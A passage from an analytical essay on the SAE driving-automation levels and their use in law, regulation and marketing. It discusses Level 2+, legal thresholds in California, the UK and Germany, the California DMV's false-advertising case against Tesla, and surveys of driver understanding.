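Wendling expects the market to keep companies honest. She argues that a firm that sold a Level 2 system as Level 3 would risk serious liability and that its competitors would probably expose it. These risks may well deter false claims of Level 3, but a misleading claim of "Level 2+" is harder to prove. Smith suggests in *Driving Automation Definitions* that a developer who states a level and an operational design domain is promising the public what the system can do. A developer who adds a plus sign seems to promise something more, but nobody can say what failure would break that promise.

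In *Time to Formally Define Level 2+ Vehicle Automation* (Safe Autonomy, 2024), the safety engineer Philip Koopman proposes that Level 2+ should mean a Level 2 system that can also change the car's route through junctions or interchanges, and that regulators should treat it like Level 3. He argues that this matters more for road safety over the next ten years than rules for driverless taxis and trucks, because Level 2+ cars are already on the road and harming people.

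Koopman's definition would turn a marketing term into a usable one, but the scale would no longer be cumulative. A Level 3 system for motorway traffic jams may be unable to turn at a junction, which is the ability that defines Level 2+. Regulators could avoid this by leaving the levels unchanged and adding a separate label for systems that handle junctions, which would be a small step towards a profile.

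### Do the numbers imply a route?

Templeton objects to the numbers themselves. He argues that a chart running from 0 upwards looks like a forecast that companies will build each level on the one below. SAE encouraged this impression at the start, when its launch material advertised "a step-wise progression through the levels" (reproduced in OEM Off-Highway's *Automated Driving*).

The products arrived in a different order. Prototypes that would now count as Level 4 completed the US military's desert race for driverless vehicles in 2005. By Templeton's account, the first commercial vehicle on the scale was a slow Level 4 shuttle with no driver controls, and Tesla's Autopilot, the first commercial Level 2 system, came later. He thinks that driver assistance and driverless cars are different technologies, and that carmakers liked the single scale because it suggested their expertise in driver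 assistance would lead them to driverless cars.

Templeton also reports that almost every company outside the traditional car industry ignored the supposed progression through the levels and went straight for driverless vehicles, so the numbers evidently didn't stop engineers from skipping levels. They may have influenced the public more. He believes they played "a small, but real role" in deaths involving Tesla's Autopilot by making it seem almost a self-driving car. This is plausible, but he offers no data to separate the effect of the levels from that of Tesla's own marketing, and he accepts that carmakers deserve much of the blame.

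Templeton's alternative is also a short shared vocabulary. He would separate driver assistance from driverless cars, and sort the latter by where they can go, with groups such as "Highway", "City-Fast" and "City-Slow". These categories would have no order, so nobody would read them as a ranking. He therefore challenges only the fourth premise. Companies and governments could keep a common language and still drop the numbers, if someone with enough influence organised the change as NHTSA did in 2016.

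### The same number, read differently

A more serious problem for the argument is that people can share a word without sharing its meaning. A vocabulary helps people coordinate only if a speaker can predict what a listener will understand. If an engineer and an official mean different things by "Level 3", they may be worse off than if they used different words, because they have no cue to ask what the other means.

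Level 3 shows how easily this can happen. SAE's definition requires the system to do all the driving within its domain. When NHTSA adopted the definitions in 2016, its summary described a Level 3 system as able to conduct "some parts of the driving task" and monitor the road "in some instances". Anyone who relied on the summary would have expected the car to do much less than SAE's definition requires.

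Experts differ as well. In Safe Autonomy (2021), Koopman pointed out that some companies use "Level 3" for a car that will stop itself safely even if the driver doesn't notice a problem, which is more than SAE requires. He took SAE's own Level 3 to mean that the driver must monitor how the vehicle is operating and be ready to take over without notice. Wendling says a Level 3 car must handle every urgent situation before handing over to the person. Both descriptions have some basis in the standard, which usually provides for a warning but also expects the person to react to an obvious breakdown without one. Still, someone deciding whether to read a book behind the wheel would get very different advice from these two descriptions. The UK's Law Commissions also found that professionals interpret the levels differently.

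Koopman could identify the companies' departures because there was a published definition to compare them with, and SAE has used later editions to clear up misunderstandings, so such disagreements don't show that the levels are useless. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), a tenth-anniversary report, says the standard developed along with the technology, at first by settling terms and later by recognising more of the human's role. But the disagreements do weaken the claim that a short scale is enough to create a common language, because much of the shared meaning comes from the standard's 52 pages, which most users of the numbers will never read.

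### The levels in 2026

Companies still use the levels to tell customers and investors what they are building. PlusAI aims to deploy its self-driving software commercially in factory-built "Level 4" trucks in 2027, according to Walford (2026) in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*. General Motors uses a plainer but less precise term, "eyes-off", for the system it plans to introduce on the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ. Walford's headline, *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ* (2026), describes the same system as "hands-off", which also fits GM's existing Super Cruise, a Level 2 system that requires the driver to watch the road. "Eyes-off" makes clear that the driver can look away, but not whether they must be ready to take over, which is the difference between Levels 3 and 4.

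SAE has responded to the confusion by changing the wording that accompanies the level numbers. SAE International's *SAE J3016 (SEP2026)* (2026) describes Level 2 as "driver support for steering AND speed", with the driver supervising continually, and Level 4 as automated driving under defined conditions, with no need for a human to drive to reduce risk. SAE warns that these short descriptions are not the definitions.

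Regulators have built the levels more deeply into their work, above all in China. *China Unveils First Mandatory Standards for L3, L4 Autonomous Driving* (Xiao and Ge, 2026) reports that the country's first binding safety standard for automated driving applies to Level 3 and Level 4 systems and takes effect in July 2027. Carmakers will have to submit a file on how each system works and what risks it poses. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (Smith, 2026) covers the wider set of Chinese rules, though Smith compiled it with the help of language models and doesn't present it as authoritative. It lists a proposal for blue-green lamps on cars with Level 3 or higher systems, and local rules in the city of Yantai for "Level 4+" delivery and cleaning vehicles. In Yantai the plus sign appears to mean "Level 4 or above", whereas in "Level 2+" it means "better than Level 2 but not Level 3".

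Officials can also borrow SAE's other terms without relying on its numbers. China Daily's *Automated driving global code greenlit* (2026) reported that the first global technical regulation on automated driving systems won formal approval in June 2026. By November, according to Smith's guide, UN officials were considering a draft explanation of what it means for a system to perform the "dynamic driving task" in real time. Regulators could keep that part of the shared vocabulary even if they gave up the levels.

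Abandoning the numbers would now be much harder than it was for NHTSA in 2016, because courts as well as agencies have begun to refer to them. In September 2026, China's Supreme People's Court issued guidance on AI disputes. According to Smith, it provides remedies for people whom a company has misled about a car's level of automation.

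## The argument from clear legal thresholds

The Chinese court guidance helps people after a company has misled them. Legislators and agencies also use the levels earlier, to decide which companies need a permit, which crashes they must report and when a person may stop watching the road. The case for writing autonomy levels into such laws has four premises. First, many legal duties need a yes-or-no test for whether they apply. Second, people and companies should know in advance how that test applies to them. Third, a public scale provides the test, with definitions that lawmakers don't have to write themselves. Fourth, officials can verify which level a system has.

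### Rules and standards

*Rules versus Standards* (1992), by the law and economics scholar Louis Kaplow, is a standard account of the costs of legal triggers. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, and a ban on "excessive" speed is a standard. The two differ in when someone decides what the law requires. Lawmakers who set a speed limit decide how fast is too fast before anyone drives, while a court applying the standard decides afterwards, for a particular driver on a particular road.

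A rule takes more work to write than a standard, because lawmakers have to study the likely situations in advance. It is easier to apply, both for drivers choosing a speed and for courts. Rules therefore suit behaviour that is common and fairly uniform, while standards suit cases that are rare or vary widely.

Suppose a rule costs 100 to write and 1 to apply to each case, and a standard costs 20 to write and 3 to apply (the numbers are invented). Over *n* cases the rule costs 100 + *n* and the standard costs 20 + 3*n*, so the rule is cheaper after 40 cases. An agency that borrows SAE's definitions might write its rule for 40 instead of 100, which would make the rule cheaper after 10 cases. But if checking each system's level adds 2 to every case, applying the rule costs as much as applying the standard, and the agency never recovers the extra cost of writing it.

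Kaplow also pointed out that a rule can be complex. Lawmakers can fix a long list of conditions in advance, and the result is still a rule. So a good argument for bright lines isn't necessarily an argument for a single number.

### Two American laws that use the levels

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announced the state's current regulations in April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The legal text, the DMV's *Order to Adopt*, defines an autonomous vehicle as one "capable or designed with the goal of operating" at SAE Level 3, 4 or 5, which excludes Level 2 cars. An autonomous vehicle may operate in autonomous mode on the state's public roads only as the regulations permit.

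The federal agency NHTSA uses the levels to decide which crashes companies have to report. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) applies when a system was switched on at any point from 30 seconds before a crash until the crash ended. The company's duties then depend on the level and on what happened:

| Most serious result of the crash | Level 1 | Level 2 | Levels 3 to 5 |
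|---|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, an airbag going off, or a pedestrian or cyclist hit | No report | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away | No report | No report | Within 5 days |
| Property damage over $1,000 | No report | No report | By the 15th of the next month |

(The five days run from when the company learns of the crash. At Levels 3 to 5 it must also report some crashes with less damage.)

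NHTSA's definitions of Levels 1 to 5 take up less than two pages because each one adopts the matching section of SAE's 2021 standard and adds a short summary. This is good evidence that a public scale makes a rule easy to write.

But borrowing SAE's definitions creates a problem when SAE revises them. Both agencies refer to the 2021 edition, and SAE has since published another. An agency that keeps the old reference may use different definitions from the engineers it regulates, but one that automatically accepts each new edition lets a private body change the law. A California bill published by LegiScan, for example, would define a "highly autonomous vehicle" as Level 4 or 5 under SAE's 2016 edition "as may be revised". SAE's decision in 2021 to let some empty cars count as Level 3 could therefore have removed them from the class without a vote by legislators.

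A company has to know whether to file a report or apply for a permit, so these duties need a yes/no trigger. But officials can get a yes or no from several facts as well as from one, and both laws use several. NHTSA's trigger depends on the level, where the crash happened, whether the system was on and how bad the result was. California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) lists changes for which a company testing driverless cars must modify its permit. These include a new SAE level, a new type of road, a new area, different hours and an increase of more than 15 miles per hour in top speed.

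Not every duty needs a trigger of this kind. A court deciding whether a driver took reasonable care applies a standard, and it can consider the car's technology without assigning it a level.

### Why the Law Commissions declined to use a level

In 2018 the UK government asked the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, to review the law on automated vehicles. Their report, *Automated Vehicles* (2022), argued against using SAE levels as a legal threshold. It still supported a clear division between systems that require attention and systems that don't, which the people they consulted wanted, partly because research shows that people are bad at watching a task they aren't actively doing. Even if the technology improves gradually, it makes no sense to blame a person for failing to notice something once they have been told they can look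 away.

Yet the Law Commissions did not tie their line to an SAE level. SAE assigns levels according to the designer's intention, and a manufacturer may intend to build a safe Level 4 car without succeeding. The Commissions wanted an authority to verify that a system worked before the person in the driving seat gained immunity from prosecution for how the car drove.

The Law Commissions had also found "considerable variation" in what people thought each level covered, even among those working in the field. Many relied on SAE's summary tables instead of the full text. A common mistake was to think that only a Level 5 system can finish a trip without human help. A Level 4 system can also do so if the whole trip is within its operational design domain. The Law Commissions give no figures for these misreadings, so it is hard to know how common they are among professionals. But they are a problem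 for the claim that people can know their legal position in advance from a level, because even a company's lawyers will look up the definition only if they realise they need to.

The boundary between Levels 3 and 4 was another difficulty. A Level 4 system must be able to reach a "minimal risk condition" by itself, but SAE allows this to be a stop in the car's own lane. A Level 3 car whose driver fails to take over might do something that looks the same. SAE also accepts that some Level 3 systems can reach a minimal risk condition in limited circumstances, and that a Level 4 system may be unable to perform its normal fallback after a rare, catastrophic failure. The definitions separate the two levels clearly enough, but the difference would be awkward to prove in court from what one car did.

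The Law Commissions therefore wrote their own test. A feature counts as self-driving if it can drive safely and legally even when nobody is monitoring the road, the vehicle or the way it drives. It may still ask the person in the driving seat to take over, provided that:

- the request is clear and reaches more than one sense, for example through vibration as well as light and sound;
- the person has enough time to understand what is happening on the road;
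- the car reduces the danger if they don't respond, at a minimum by stopping in its lane with the hazard lights flashing.

The person doesn't have to react to anything on the road without such a request. This makes the test stricter than Level 3, where SAE expects the person to deal with an obvious failure such as a burst tyre. The Law Commissions thought this expectation unrealistic, since even attentive drivers often panic and brake hard, and 612 people died in crashes involving tyre blow-outs in the United States in 2019. The test is more lenient than Level 4, because the system's safety can depend on a person responding to a request.

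A legislature could have got close to this result by writing "Level 3 or above" and adding the same conditions. But the level would then have added very little, because an official who had checked all the conditions would no longer need to know it. The Law Commissions' reasoning weakens the case for using this particular scale to set a clear legal threshold, but not the case for having such a threshold.

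### The Automated Vehicles Act 2024

The UK Parliament adopted the central idea in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. Under the Act, a vehicle passes the "self-driving test" if its designers intend a feature to let it travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally. Travelling autonomously means, among other things, that no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". A vehicle is therefore not travelling autonomously if someone in a control room is watching through cameras, ready to brake. The Law Commissions were at first willing to allow some remote monitoring of this kind, but the people they consulted persuaded them to apply one test to everyone.

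Under the British test, officials have to judge each vehicle for the places and circumstances in which it is meant to travel, so a car could pass for motorways and fail for city streets. The test includes the conditions of use, which people tend to leave out when they quote an SAE level.

In Kaplow's terms, Parliament combined a rule with a standard. The rule is that a feature can't pass if it needs someone to watch the road, however well it drives. But the Act defines "safely" as "to an acceptably safe standard" and "legally" as with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. These definitions work as a standard because someone still has to decide what is acceptable.

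That work is unfinished. On 17 June 2026, the government began consulting on principles for judging safety, as the minister Lightwood (2026) told Parliament in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*. CMS, in *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), reports that there are ten draft principles and expects the Act to be fully in operation in the second half of 2027. The consultation document, *Automated Vehicles: Statement of Safety Principles Consultation*, leaves the details of authorisation for later and the safety of handing control back to a person to other parts of the regulatory framework. A 2018 law already allows ministers to list vehicles that can drive themselves, but the lawyers Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026) noted in June that the list was still empty.

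Much of the unfinished work behind this delay concerns how safe is safe enough and how a car should hand over control. SAE's levels don't cover either question, so Britain would have faced both even if it had used the levels instead of writing a new test. California faces them too. Its level threshold determines who needs a permit, but an applicant must also describe a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. "Unreasonable" is a standard, much like "acceptably safe". Manufacturers in California can use the levels to learn early that they have to apply, which is useful, but most of the uncertainty remains.

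### One traffic-jam feature in three jurisdictions

Suppose a car can drive itself in slow motorway traffic. It stays in its lane and warns the person in the driver's seat ten seconds before they need to take over. If they don't respond, it stops. The manufacturer designed it as a Level 3 system.

Countries already share some technical rules for such a feature. UN Regulation 157, which came into force in January 2021 in the UK and 53 other places, covers systems that keep a car in its lane for extended periods on motorway-type roads. It requires the system to give the driver at least ten seconds to take over, and it initially limited speeds to 60 kilometres per hour. Mercedes received the first approval, from the German authorities, in December 2021. But the regulation governs the equipment, and each country decides who is responsible when something goes wrong.

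Suppose an overhead sign closes the lane ahead. The car doesn't recognise the sign and continues without asking the person, who is answering email, to take over. It then scrapes a maintenance lorry.

In California the car is an autonomous vehicle because its feature is Level 3. The DMV gives traffic-jam features as an example of what its rules cover. A police officer who sees the violation can issue a notice to the manufacturer, which has 72 hours to respond, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech. But state law still treats the person in the driver's seat as the vehicle's "operator", and the notice doesn't settle whether that person was also at fault or who pays for the damage to the lorry.

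Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2017 to allow "highly" and "fully" automated driving functions, without using SAE's numbers. The person who switches on such a function is still legally the driver. They may turn their attention away from the road but must remain *wahrnehmungsbereit*, ready to perceive. They must take over when the car prompts them to, and also when "obvious circumstances" show that the conditions for using the function no longer hold. Members of Germany's upper house suggested that important road signs might count as obvious, so the driver could be at fault in the closed-lane case even though the car gave no warning. The car's registered keeper is generally liable to the lorry's owner even if the keeper was not at fault.

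In Great Britain today, no vehicle is on the official list yet, so the person is a driver and is responsible for missing the sign. Once the new scheme is running and the feature has been authorised, they will be a "user-in-charge", and nobody will be able to prosecute them for how the car drove. In the Law Commissions' design, a regulator would deal with the company that put the car forward for authorisation, and an insurer would pay the lorry's owner directly. If the car had asked the person to take over and the ten seconds had passed, they would be responsible as a driver again.

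| | Who answers for the missed sign? | Must the person act without a request? |
|---|---|---|
| California | The manufacturer gets the notice; the person's own fault is a separate question | SAE's definition mentions only obvious vehicle failures |
| Germany | Possibly the driver | Yes, in "obvious circumstances" |
| Great Britain in 2026 | The driver | Yes, as in any car |
| Great Britain after authorisation | The authorised company | No |

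The feature is Level 3 in every row, so a person who knows only the level can't tell whether it is legally safe to read email. This can happen even where a law relies on SAE's category. According to the Law Commissions, French law defines "partially automated vehicles" in terms of Level 3, but also requires their users to take over immediately for police officers and emergency vehicles, which is demanding for someone wearing headphones.

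Supporters of the levels can reasonably reply that SAE never meant them to decide who pays for a damaged lorry. SAE calls its standard "descriptive and informative, rather than normative". Countries can use the same technical categories and still disagree about liability, just as they measure age in the same way but set different drinking ages. Shared categories help a manufacturer, which can identify its Level 3 products once and then look up each country's rules. They are less useful to a driver who crosses a border and assumes that the same level brings the same duties.

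### Does law need six levels?

The person in the driver's seat mostly needs to know whether they have to watch the road. British law adds a second distinction, between features that need a user-in-charge and features that don't. *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*, a guide by the law firm SHMA, quotes the official examples of a motorway system, which drives for only part of a journey, and a self-driving airport shuttle, which completes the whole trip. Germany made a similar distinction in 2021, when it created a separate category for vehicles that drive without a driver in approved areas under a human "technical supervisor".

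The best argument for more levels is that different laws need different thresholds. NHTSA's reporting duties start at Level 2 and increase at Level 3. California's permits start at Level 3, while the bill on LegiScan would create a class that starts at Level 4. A scale with six levels has five boundaries, and each lawmaker can choose one without writing new definitions or adopting anyone else's policy.

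However, the duties in these laws differ only across the boundaries between Levels 1 and 2, 2 and 3, and 3 and 4, so four classes would serve the laws as well as six. The argument therefore supports a short ordered scale with several steps, though not necessarily SAE's.

An ordered scale is especially convenient for duties on manufacturers. If one law covers Level 2 and above and another covers Level 3 and above, every system under the second law is also under the first, and a company can see which duties it adds as it moves up. This doesn't work for duties on users, whose job changes between levels instead of growing. A law that required users to stay awake at "Level 3 or above" would wrongly apply to a passenger asleep in a Level 4 car. For users, the legislature has to name the specific levels and gains little from their order.

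### Companies that choose the lower level

A threshold gives companies a reason to stay just below it. Tesla is the most discussed example. The company told California's DMV that its "Full Self-Driving" system would remain Level 2 even after release to all customers, according to Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021). Electrek, a trade news site, has reported that Tesla declares few autonomous miles to the DMV because the features it sells count as driver assistance.

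The same choice now affects taxis. Electrek's *Tesla lobbies CA to keep robotaxi data hidden as Waymo pushes transparency* (2025) describes Tesla's California ride-hailing service, which uses a Level 2 system and a human driver. Tesla accepted "reasonable regulations", such as driver training and more information for customers, but opposed tougher rules on Level 2 systems used for ride-hailing.

These reports show that Tesla benefits from a Level 2 classification, but not that it chose the level to avoid duties, because Level 2 is the correct classification for a system designed to need constant supervision. The lower level also restricts Tesla's marketing. The company can't tell customers to stop watching the road, and the DMV has found some of its product names misleading. If a manufacturer isn't ready to take responsibility for the driving, legislators should be glad that it keeps the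 driver in charge.

Drivers may stop supervising anyway. A system that needs help every few minutes keeps its driver alert, but one that needs help once a month may not, and that one failure can still be fatal. If the legal burden rises sharply at Level 3, companies have a reason to keep improving their Level 2 systems without ever moving to Level 3, which leaves more people doing the kind of monitoring that humans do worst. The Law Commissions recognised this problem and argued that the law should give companies a clear commercial advantage for building cars that are safe without human monitoring.

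California's main defence is not to rely on the company's own label. The DMV may use "any relevant information" to decide whether a vehicle has Level 3, 4 or 5 features. After companies commented on the draft, California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explained that the department had added demonstrations by the manufacturer, reports from other regulators, and the media as examples.

California's definition covers vehicles that are capable of operating at these levels *or* designed to, while Britain's requires both the intention *and* the capability. The difference makes sense because the two thresholds have opposite effects. Crossing California's brings new duties, so a company may be tempted to understate what its car is for, but the "or" means that a modest statement of intent doesn't exempt a capable car. Crossing Britain's gives the user immunity, so a company may be tempted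 to exaggerate, and requiring both means that intention alone doesn't qualify a car. A company that understates its system in Britain leaves the driver with full responsibility.

But "capable" is hard to prove, since no set of tests can establish a system's level. The premise that officials can verify the level is weakest here. In a contested case, the DMV would have to weigh design documents, demonstrations and news reports, which is much more like applying a standard than a speed limit.

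Companies can misclassify easy cases as well. NHTSA found that, under earlier versions of its reporting order, companies had classified Level 2 systems as automated driving systems and vice versa. A company might report too low a level for strategic reasons, but reporting too high a level only brings extra duties, so some of these mistakes were probably honest. NHTSA doesn't say how many there were or whether they were misunderstandings or slips on a form. Still, these companies had engineers and lawyers, and an incomplete or untruthful report can now bring a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

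Lawmakers can also spread duties over two thresholds, so that a company gains less by staying below either one. NHTSA already does this by requiring reports of the most serious Level 2 crashes. California law requires sellers to tell buyers of new cars with partial automation what the features can and can't do, and a bill from the California Legislature (2025) would add a duty to report Level 2 crashes to the state. This approach requires a scale with more than one dividing line, even if the person behind the wheel only wants to know whether to watch the road.

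## The argument from clear labels for buyers and users

Supporters of autonomy levels argue that clear labels help in two ways. A public scale limits how much sellers can exaggerate what a car's automated features do, and users can learn from the level number what they still have to do behind the wheel. The first claim can be true even if the second is false, since a judge can hold a carmaker to "Level 2" when none of its customers know what Level 2 means.

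### California's case against Tesla

From May 2021, Tesla's website advertised driver assistance features as "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and described a system designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". According to the California DMV's *Accusation* (2022), the site also said that owners would only have to get in and tell the car where to go. If they said nothing, the car would look up the destination in their calendar, and on arrival it would find a parking space. The DMV argued that these names and descriptions presented the cars as autonomous vehicles, which they weren't.

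Tesla had also published a disclaimer that the features "require active driver supervision and do not make the vehicle autonomous". The DMV replied that a disclaimer that contradicts a misleading claim doesn't cure it. Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024) reports that Tesla asked at a June 2024 hearing for the case to be dismissed. Its lawyers pointed to the disclaimers and said that "capability" referred to what the cars would do after future software updates. Administrative law judge Juliet Cox let the case continue.

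Cox heard the evidence over five days in July 2025 and proposed a decision that November. According to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*, Cox wrote that the name "Autopilot" followed "a long but unlawful tradition" of misleading consumers through ambiguity, and that "Full Self-Driving" was "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual". Cox recommended suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. According to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), the department adopted the findings in December but permanently stayed the suspension of the manufacturing licence and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" before it would suspend the dealer licence.

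On 17 February 2026, the California DMV announced in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* that Tesla had complied and stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", so the DMV suspended neither licence.

Four days before that announcement, Tesla had sued to overturn the ruling. It complained that the DMV had called no consumer witnesses and had relied almost entirely on one law professor (KFI AM 640, *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Self-Driving Ad Dispute*, 2026). The professor was probably Bryant Walker Smith, the former member of the SAE levels committee, whom Stanford CIS's *Elon Musk's self-driving Tesla lies are finally catching up to him* identifies as an expert witness for the DMV. Tesla also insisted that nobody could buy or use the features without seeing repeated statements that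 they didn't make the car autonomous (Petrow-Cohen, *Tesla pushes back against California's regulators*, 2026).

### What the levels contributed

In 2022, the DMV accused Tesla of presenting its cars as "autonomous vehicles". Neither the accusation nor the DMV's two announcements mention an SAE level, but the levels matter to the charge because Tesla's features were Level 2 and California's legal definition of an autonomous vehicle starts at Level 3, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1398 (Gonzalez)* notes. Mexico Business News' *Tesla Faces 30-Day Sales Risk Over Autopilot Misleading Ads* also quotes Cox's finding that Tesla had "misrepresented the level of automation currently available", although "level" may have its ordinary meaning there.

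The scale also made it harder for Tesla to describe the same product differently to different audiences. Three weeks before Cox proposed the decision, Tesla (2025) filed comments with another California regulator, which was considering rules for driver assistance in ride-hailing. Tesla reproduced SAE's chart, described Full Self-Driving (Supervised) as Level 2, and argued that a Level 2 system doesn't make a vehicle autonomous because the driver has to monitor the road. Telling the DMV that its cars drove themselves would have contradicted the argument it had just made against restrictions.

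This only partly supports the first claim. The disputed advertising contained names and descriptions, and SAE's definitions can't establish what an ordinary buyer understands by "Autopilot". Six levels also weren't necessary in this case, since only the boundary between Levels 2 and 3 mattered. Nearly five years passed between the first advertisements in the case and Tesla's compliance.

Buyers may find it hard to enforce the boundary themselves. In October 2026, a US appeals court threw out an order that had let Tesla's California customers bring class actions over its self-driving promises, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). A single buyer's loss may be too small to justify a lawsuit, which leaves much of the enforcement to regulators.

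### Laws on what sellers may call a car

California has a marketing law that uses the levels. *Vehicle Code section 24011.5*, as published by Public.Law, bars manufacturers and dealers from naming or describing a Level 2 feature in a way that would lead a reasonable person to believe it makes the car autonomous. The law takes its definition of Level 2 from the 2021 edition of J3016. According to California State Senate material supporting the bill, unclear names made it easy for an average buyer to believe that a Level 2 car was fully autonomous and then pay less attention to the road. The text dates from January 2023, after the advertisements in the accusation against Tesla.

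In effect, this bans selling Level 2 as something higher, and it is the clearest example of a public scale limiting what sellers can say. A court can take both categories from SAE and concentrate on what the advertising implies. But "a reasonable person" is a standard in Kaplow's sense, so a company can't know in advance from the level exactly which names are legal. The law also forbids sellers from implying that a feature has functions it lacks. This covers exaggerations within Level 2 that the number alone wouldn't expose, such as a claim that a motorway system can handle city junctions.

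Britain instead restricts the terms companies can use to market vehicles. Under the Automated Vehicles Act, *Part 4 Marketing restrictions* (2024) lets ministers reserve terms for authorised vehicles. The government made the regulations in July 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles (Marketing Restrictions) Regulations 2026* (2026). Connected Automated Driving's *New regulation to protect terms used to describe self-driving vehicles in Great Britain* lists eight reserved terms. Four of them are "self-driving", "driverless", "drive itself" and "drive autonomously". The other four are the words "automated" and "autonomous", each either alone or followed by "driving". The restrictions take effect on 7 January 2027. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* notes that they cover "automated" and "autonomous" only when the words describe the vehicle as a whole, so a company can still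 advertise "autonomous emergency braking".

A second offence covers any commercial message likely to confuse users into thinking that an unauthorised vehicle can travel autonomously. The government intends it to cover newer terms such as "robotaxi" and "AI driver". The maximum penalty for either offence is two years in prison and an unlimited fine.

None of the eight terms is a level. ITS UK (2025), a transport industry body, recommended that companies use "L3", "L4" and "L5" correctly, while conceding that companies might not use these labels in marketing. The government chose words that buyers already know and tied them to official authorisation. A company needs that authorisation to call its product "self-driving", but it assigns the product's SAE level itself.

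According to the government's 2025 consultation on protecting marketing terms, a company that called an unauthorised car "self-driving" would commit an offence even if it added "under human supervision". It would also commit an offence if it truthfully said in a television advertisement that it had applied for permission for its car to drive itself. The government argued that viewers don't absorb the precise meaning of every statement and may form only a general association between the car and self-driving.

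Britain and California appear to treat Tesla's two names in opposite ways. California's DMV objected to "Autopilot" but accepted "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". From January 2027, using "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" to sell an unauthorised car to British drivers would apparently be an offence because the name contains "self-driving". "Autopilot" isn't on the British list, so a prosecutor would have to show that the marketing was likely to confuse people. The product is Level 2 in both places, so Tesla can't determine from the level which name it may use.

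China's industry ministry also banned names and marketing that presented driver assistance as autonomous driving in February 2025, according to the same consultation. The following month, three students died in a Xiaomi SU7 that had been using an assisted-driving mode. In April, the ministry told companies not to advertise such features with terms including "smart driving" and "intelligent driving", and Xiaomi renamed its "Pilot Pro" system "Assisted Driving Pro".

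A legislature can therefore use a scale to restrain sellers, as California does, but it doesn't need one. Britain and China have set similar limits without asking buyers or advertisers to learn any numbers.

### How drivers interpret names

The second claim, that a number tells users what to do, depends on what drivers understand. The best evidence that labels influence this understanding comes from a study of names by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers. *What's in a name* (Teoh, 2020) reports a nationally representative telephone survey of 2,005 drivers in 2018. Interviewers gave each driver the names of two Level 2 systems, chosen at random from five, and asked which activities would be safe while each system was on. They didn't name the manufacturer or explain what the system could do.

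*New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (IIHS, 2019) reports that 48 per cent of drivers who heard the name "Autopilot" thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33 per cent or less for each of the other names. Six per cent thought a nap would be safe with "Autopilot", compared with 3 per cent for the others. Each name received about 800 answers (2,005 × 2 ÷ 5), so the margin of error on the 48 per cent figure is about 3.5 percentage points, and chance is unlikely to explain a gap of at least 15 points.

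The survey is good evidence that a name can mislead people. It doesn't show whether a number would have corrected them, because the interviewers never mentioned the level. It also doesn't refute Tesla's defence, since Tesla's customers see disclaimers as well as names. A poll that Tesla itself presented in the DMV case is more relevant to that defence. Electrek, a frequent critic of the company, reports that about a third of buyers in the poll were at least partly confused by what the names implied.

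Some of the answers in Teoh's survey also show the limits of a number. Level 2 means the driver must supervise, but it doesn't specify whether the driver's hands must stay on the wheel. IIHS points out that four of the systems warned drivers who took their hands off the wheel, while Cadillac's Super Cruise used a camera to check where the driver was looking. Drivers who thought they could take their hands off the wheel with Super Cruise therefore weren't necessarily wrong.

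A second IIHS study tested whether people could tell what a system was doing at a given moment. Eighty volunteers watched videos filmed from behind the wheel of a 2017 Mercedes-Benz, and half of them first received a short introduction to the dashboard symbols. Most of the untrained volunteers had trouble recognising when lane centring was inactive. Many of the trained ones noticed, but often couldn't explain why it had stopped working. A driver can know that a car is Level 2 and still fail to notice that they have to steer again.

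### Whether drivers can match levels to duties

British surveys suggest that people are confused about what cars can do, and that this has changed little. The government's consultation summarises three of them:

| Survey | Sample | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| #TestingAutomation, 2018 | 1,567 car owners in seven countries | 71 per cent overall, and 53 per cent in the UK, thought they could already buy a car that drives itself |
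| Thatcham Research, 2022 | 2,000 UK car owners | 52 per cent thought so, including 77 per cent of those aged 17 to 25 |
| Department for Transport, 2023 | 4,027 people in the UK | 50 per cent were unsure whether a vehicle could legally drive itself, 26 per cent thought it could, and 24 per cent thought it couldn't |

In the 2018 survey, 18 per cent of British drivers thought that a car advertised with automatic steering, braking and acceleration would let them "sit back and relax". Those functions fit Level 2, so these drivers had understood what the car does but not what they still had to do. SAE had published its levels four years earlier, but many of the drivers had probably never come across them, or had learned about these systems from advertising. The survey therefore doesn't show that people misread the levels.

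A survey by J.D. Power, a market research company, came closer to testing SAE's vocabulary. It asked drivers to choose the best of seven definitions of a "fully automated, self-driving vehicle" and counted the definitions that matched Levels 4 and 5 as correct. Drivers who thought they knew more about the subject scored worse. In Streetsblog USA's *We're Using The Wrong Tools To Educate Drivers About Vehicle Automation*, Koopman objected to the question. SAE tells people not to use the term "self-driving" because its meaning varies. It also says that calling a Level 4 feature "fully automated" is incorrect, so one of the survey's two "correct" answers was wrong.

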